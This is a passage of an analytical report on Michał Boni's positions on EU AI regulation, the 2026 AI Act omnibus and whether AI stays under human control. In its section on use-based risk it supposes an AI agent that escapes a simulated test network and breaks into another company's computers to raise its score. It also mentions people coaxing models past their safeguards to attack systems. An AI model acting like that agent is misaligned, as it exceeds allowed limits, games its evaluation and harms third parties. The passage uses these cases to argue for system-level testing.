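His complaint about laws that do not fit together applies much better. Boni says lawmakers write rules for one area without regard to another, and companies then face overlapping procedures, above all for reporting. For example, if a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the GDPR will usually require it to assess the risks to personal data, and the AI Act will require it to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Act lets the bank build the second assessment on the first, but the bank still has to work out which questions overlap, and two authorities may read the answers. The common templates that the Polish government requested would help without removing either safeguard.

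Boni also says that many regulations lack clear guidelines and tools, and that companies and authorities make too little use of software that could automate the paperwork. In the paper, as in his 2024 comments, he expresses particular concern for small and medium-sized companies.

Boni offers as a model the "bottom-up" method that Poland adopted in 2025, when Tusk, prime minister again since 2023, launched a deregulation drive. A business-led initiative called SprawdzaMY ("we check") collects complaints about burdensome rules. According to XYZ's *Poland's deregulation drive*, the initiative's team identifies barriers and drafts proposals, and a government team then takes them forward with the ministries and the Government Legislation Centre, so that good ideas are less likely to get lost in the administration.

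The Polish method is attractive because people who deal with a rule every day often know best which parts of it are pointless. But entrepreneurs notice the burden a rule places on them more readily than its benefits to others. An employer knows how long it takes to document a hiring tool, while a rejected applicant may not know that the tool exists. In his 2021 paper Boni wanted workers, citizens and consumers to take part in governing AI, and a fair version of the Polish method would have to include them too. Its proposals would also have to go to someone other than a Polish government team, which can remove Polish additions to EU law but cannot rewrite the EU law itself. Boni calls the method only "a first step".

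The deregulation drive hasn't stopped Poland from creating new burdens either. An article on 4liberty.eu, a network of liberal think tanks, describes some policies as inconsistent with deregulation. It also cites a useful rule against gold-plating, "EU+zero", under which national lawmakers add no requirements of their own when they implement a directive.

The 2025 paper mostly extends what Boni said in 2024, when he was already asking for guidance, codes and help for small firms. His interest in lighter regulation is much older. Another article on 4liberty.eu quotes his 2009 report "Poland 2030", which warned that uncompetitive regulation was holding Poland back in the race for capital. In Parliament in 2017, he opposed several new obligations for companies that used robots.

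Boni's emphasis has changed, however. In 2024 he thought companies could live with the AI Act because many of them already did what it required. In 2025 he wrote of bureaucratic burdens "limiting business freedoms and opportunities for growth". These views can both be true, because one law may be manageable even if a dozen together are not. But simplification may remove duties that guidance would keep and explain, and Boni does not say in the introduction which duties he would remove.

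### The digital omnibus on AI

The EU has since made some of these choices. The Commission presented its digital omnibus in November 2025, shortly before Boni's paper came out. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the package consists of one proposal that would change the GDPR and the laws on data and cybersecurity, and another that amends the AI Act. The Commission also plans a wider "fitness check" of the combined effect of its digital rules, due in early 2027, which comes closer to addressing Boni's complaint about laws that do not fit together.

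The AI proposal is now law, as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Its most important effect is on the timetable, which now runs as follows:

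| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as the one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans added by the omnibus; marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
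| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The omnibus gives companies 16 more months to comply in the listed areas and one more year for products. It also tightens the Act with new bans that cover "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

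The argument for delay is that the EU had not put in place what providers needed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce the standards that providers of high-risk systems would need by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a new one of August 2025. In its text of the omnibus, the Council of the EU adds that many countries were late in setting up authorities and that these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also says the changes do not lower the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Polish business groups wanted more time as well. Lewiatan (2025), an employers' confederation, welcomed the new dates, while ZPP's *Open letter on the Digital Omnibus proposal* demanded an unconditional two-year pause for every part of the Act not yet in force, citing competition from the United States.

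Critics doubt that the changes leave protection intact. A February 2026 study for Parliament's internal market committee found that the Commission's package tended to weaken both data protection and the supervision of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*. MLex's *EU 'digital omnibus' plan risks gutting GDPR and AI Act* reports that the European consumer organisation BEUC had given a similar warning before the package appeared. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), links the changes to American pressure and lobbying by technology companies. It cites an estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier.

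The critics are right that a delay leaves people less protected, even if it removes none of the duties. Until December 2027, an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects will have to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, without the testing and records that the AI Act will require. Some of this loss of protection may be permanent, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems.

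A delay also does little to simplify the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she dismisses the omnibus as largely cosmetic because it mainly delays the rules. Boni's introduction doesn't commit him to her view or to the critics'. By his own 2024 test, whether a company can find out what the law requires of it, the extra months are useful only if somebody uses them to write the missing guidance. By October 2026 the standards bodies had finished only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest.

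## How does Boni see the risk that people lose control to AI?

Boni's advice on the AI Act assumes that people can control AI if they assess each application for risk. In March 2024 comments reported by Poland Insight, he called AI "controllable" and described the technology itself as neutral. He has said much less about what should happen if a system stops following instructions, although he addressed that question in Parliament.

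### From obedient robots to neutral technology

In its 2016 opinion on robotics, for which Boni was rapporteur, LIBE wanted people to keep control of AI systems by having the systems obey them. The European Parliament's report shows that the committee was thinking especially of systems with built-in autonomy, including those capable of "self-learning or even evolving to self-modify". Such systems are hard to supervise because they can change after inspectors have approved them. LIBE also wanted developers and users always to take account of the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a serious risk is no reason to delay protecting people. The committee acknowledged that defining such principles and putting them into practice would need more research.

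The amendments Boni tabled on the same file, listed by Parltrack, contain two further ideas about control. One was that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics should govern how developers give robots and AI autonomy and the ability to learn. In Asimov's science fiction, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless they would cause such harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. JURI had already pointed out in its draft that nobody can convert these laws into machine code, so they have to bind the people who design, make and operate robots.

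Boni's other, more practical idea was that joint work between people and robots should rest on "predictability and directability". He proposed a paragraph on such work in both ITRE and JURI. He did not define the two terms, but presumably a machine is predictable if the people working with it can tell what it will do next, and directable if they can change what it does. A warehouse robot that always takes the same route but does not respond to the stop button is predictable but not directable.

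Boni was also less sure than JURI that autonomy would make it impossible to say who was responsible for harm. JURI wrote that the traditional rules "would not" identify who should pay if a robot made autonomous decisions. Boni proposed "may not", but JURI kept its wording.

In the European Parliament's plenary debate of February 2017, Kaja Kallas, the Estonian liberal who drafted ITRE's opinion, warned members against thinking about robots in terms of Star Wars and Terminator. Boni did not talk about such scenarios either, but he gave the fast development of learning machines as his reason for wanting rules, standards and a monitored register of all AI. That register would have covered AI systems regardless of their use, whereas he later emphasized applications.

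Boni put the question of control most dramatically in 2021, when he asked in the introduction to his Martens Centre paper whether humans can "retain control over the technology or will the technology take control of humanity". He calls this a key challenge but does not estimate how likely either outcome is. Instead he asks which tools are needed to keep control of AI's development and "foremost to multiply the possible opportunities it offers". This is a different question, because a government can control development by deciding what to fund, permit and inspect, and still be unable to stop a particular system that goes wrong. His governance proposals, such as impact assessments early in development, mainly address the control of development.

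By 2024 Boni was saying that AI is "neither bad nor good, it's neutral", and that its applications often depend on people, countries and companies. He called it controllable just after mentioning the tests that ethics experts had prepared, so he seems to have meant that a company can find out what risks an application creates and then limit them. This is weaker control than directability, because a company can answer every question about its software's risks and still be unable to correct the software quickly once it is running.

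He also said that one purpose of the AI Act is to protect "our subjectivity". This probably translates the Polish word *podmiotowość*, which means a person's standing as someone who acts and decides, and not merely as the object of other people's decisions. People can lose this standing even when AI works exactly as its owner wants. For example, a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her has no chance to object.

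### The 2026 congress talk

Boni returned to the subject on 22 April 2026 in a debate called "Technology, People, Balance" at the European Economic Congress, an annual business and policy conference in Katowice. The Digital Poland Foundation's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarizes what he said. Boni chairs the foundation, so the summary is probably faithful, but its wording may not be his.

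The foundation introduces the talk by describing AI as a powerful support for medicine and business that also raises concerns about privacy, equality and independence. It asks whether people can preserve their well-being and agency. Its list of Boni's own points covers discrimination and privacy but not medicine, and gives no example of the "many benefits" he sees in AI.

Boni's first concern was that AI can reinforce biases and lead to flawed decisions and discrimination if it is "left unchecked and poorly trained". He wanted the law to guarantee that organisations reduce these risks, and he wanted developers to build in ethics from the design stage. He added that regulation must not be excessive, but the summary gives no example of a rule he thinks goes too far.

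In 2026 Boni was harsher about technology companies than in 2024, when he stressed that many of them already analysed their risks. He called for rules to curb their desire to profit at any cost, and warned that breaches of privacy and opaque algorithms can lead to addiction and harm the youngest members of society. The foundation calls these "trauma algorithms" without explaining the term, which may refer to systems that keep showing people distressing material because it holds their attention. Boni had also worried about dependence in 2017, but his concern then was emotional attachment to robots, and he proposed ethical guidance. In 2026 he blamed the profit motive, which guidance alone is unlikely to change.

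Much of the talk was about adaptability, which the foundation calls "our new currency", along with digital skills. Boni proposed programmes that would involve different generations and both the public and private sectors, to help people stay creative and adjust to hybrid forms of work. In 2017 he was already asking for programmes to help workers through the transition, and one of his amendments would have included digital skills in all teaching, from the early school years to vocational training. When the Digital Poland Foundation (2026) announced his re-election as chairman in June, it promised training in "future-ready skills" and more work on protecting children online.

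People who adapt to AI can still lose control to it. A recruiter may adapt to hiring software by learning to approve its rankings quickly, and end up deciding less than before. For her to stay in control, a training programme would have to teach her when to overrule the software, and her employer would have to give her time to do it.

The foundation ends its account by calling AI "a groundbreaking tool, but only a tool" and saying that avoiding "the threat of its autonomy" requires global standards, informed business leaders, politicians who understand AI, and cooperation among everyone involved. This passage follows the list of Boni's points and probably paraphrases his conclusion.

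If AI is only a tool, it is hard to see how its autonomy could threaten anyone. JURI wrote in its 2017 report that growing autonomy makes it harder to regard robots as "simple tools". Perhaps Boni means that AI ought to remain a tool, and that keeping it one requires standards and well-informed leaders. That would be consistent, but it would also make "only a tool" a goal, and people would have to check whether each new system meets it.

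### Does the danger lie only in how people use AI?

Boni's 2024 remarks suggest an argument, although he does not set it out in steps:

1. AI has no value of its own, good or bad.
2. Harm comes from the way people, companies and states apply it.
3. Regulation should therefore assess applications.

The assessment of this argument that follows is analysis, not a criticism that anyone is known to have put to Boni.

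There are good reasons to judge AI by its use. A language model's mistake in a recipe spoils a dinner, but a family may lose its home if a bank relies on the same model to decide about loans. In its comments on Poland's draft AI law, the employers' confederation Konfederacja Lewiatan (2024) also wanted inspectors to focus on specific uses rather than the systems themselves, which small start-ups often develop. It accepted that the law should protect fundamental rights, but argued that not every risk to them should lead to a ban on developing a system or an order to withdraw it completely.

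The claim that AI is neutral is reasonable for the technology as a whole, just as chemistry is neither good nor bad. But a finished system is not neutral, because training gives it tendencies before anyone buys it. A hiring tool trained on decisions biased against women will rank them too low whichever employer uses it. Boni's own warning about poorly trained AI implies this. He could answer that people did the training and so are still the source of the harm, but then a regulator would have to examine the training as well as how the system is used.

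General-purpose AI models are harder to fit into the argument, because some of their risks arise before anyone decides how to use them. Suppose a thousand companies build products on one model, and a certain prompt makes the model reveal confidential documents. Each company could assess its own product carefully and still miss the flaw. A company that found it might block that prompt, but only the developer could correct the model for everyone.

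A model's abilities can also be dangerous in themselves. Piotr Sankowski, a Polish computer scientist, told Czarnecka (2026), in *Czy AI nas zabije?* ("Will AI kill us?"), that people can already use AI models fairly effectively to attack computer systems, and can persuade some models to help despite their safeguards. The attacker is to blame, as Boni would expect, but assessing applications would miss attackers, who do not submit theirs. The developer can test the model for such abilities and strengthen its safeguards. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already require this of the developers of the most capable ones. A summary of a presentation on the Act in Poland, *Podsumowanie prezentacji* (2025), also lists requirements for managing an AI system's whole life cycle among the law's aims.

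AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could pose an even harder problem for the argument. Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking skills on a simulated network, and the agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into another company's computers to get a better score. The harm would happen during testing, before any customer had used the agent.

Boni could reply that testing is also a use of AI, and that people chose to do it. This is partly right, since someone assessing the test's risks could ask whether the agent can reach outside systems. But the developer didn't plan for the agent to break into another company, so an assessor who looked only at the plan would probably miss the danger. To foresee it, she would need to know about the agent itself, specifically what it tends to do when it is trying to score well.

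He has a better reply in his own earlier work. Predictability and directability are qualities of a system, and people can test for them before they choose a use. The agent in the example would do badly on both, since it exceeds the limits its developer set and does something the developer did not expect. The register Boni wanted in 2017 would have covered systems too. His 2026 call for global standards also makes more sense if some dangers travel with a model across borders than if they all arise from local uses.

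Boni could add that in 2024 he was mainly talking about companies that would have to apply a new law. Most of them buy or adapt AI, so they are right to start with the application. Together, these replies form a reasonable position in which developers answer for their models and companies for how they use them. But he would have to give up the idea that AI is neutral until someone applies it.

### Catastrophic risk, alignment and a pause

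Boni came closest to addressing catastrophic risk, meaning harm to whole societies or to humanity, in 2021, when he raised a question about technology taking control but left it unanswered. Searches under his name turn up no fuller statement on this risk, and nothing on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend) or on whether developers should pause their work. His views on these subjects are unknown, though he may have discussed them at events that nobody wrote up.

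Others in Poland have taken clear positions. Chrabota (2026), in *AI zaczyna być zagrożeniem jak atom. Potrzebne są podobne ograniczenia* ("AI is becoming a threat like the atom. Similar restrictions are needed"), argues that AI is approaching the danger nuclear technology posed and that governments should restrict it similarly. He also reports the economist Jeffrey Sachs's complaint that the American administration ignores appeals to slow AI down and has neither the people nor the tools to assess the risks.

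Boni's institutions have addressed human control more generally. In late 2026 the Digital Poland Foundation published a survey in which Poles said they wanted people to keep control over the country's most important decisions. It also publicised a conference in Warsaw, held from 3 to 5 December, on developing AI in ways that strengthen human autonomy, creativity and well-being. At an earlier event in a related series, SWPS University had Boni moderate a panel on how to design AI that humanity can trust, but the university's announcement does not include his answer.
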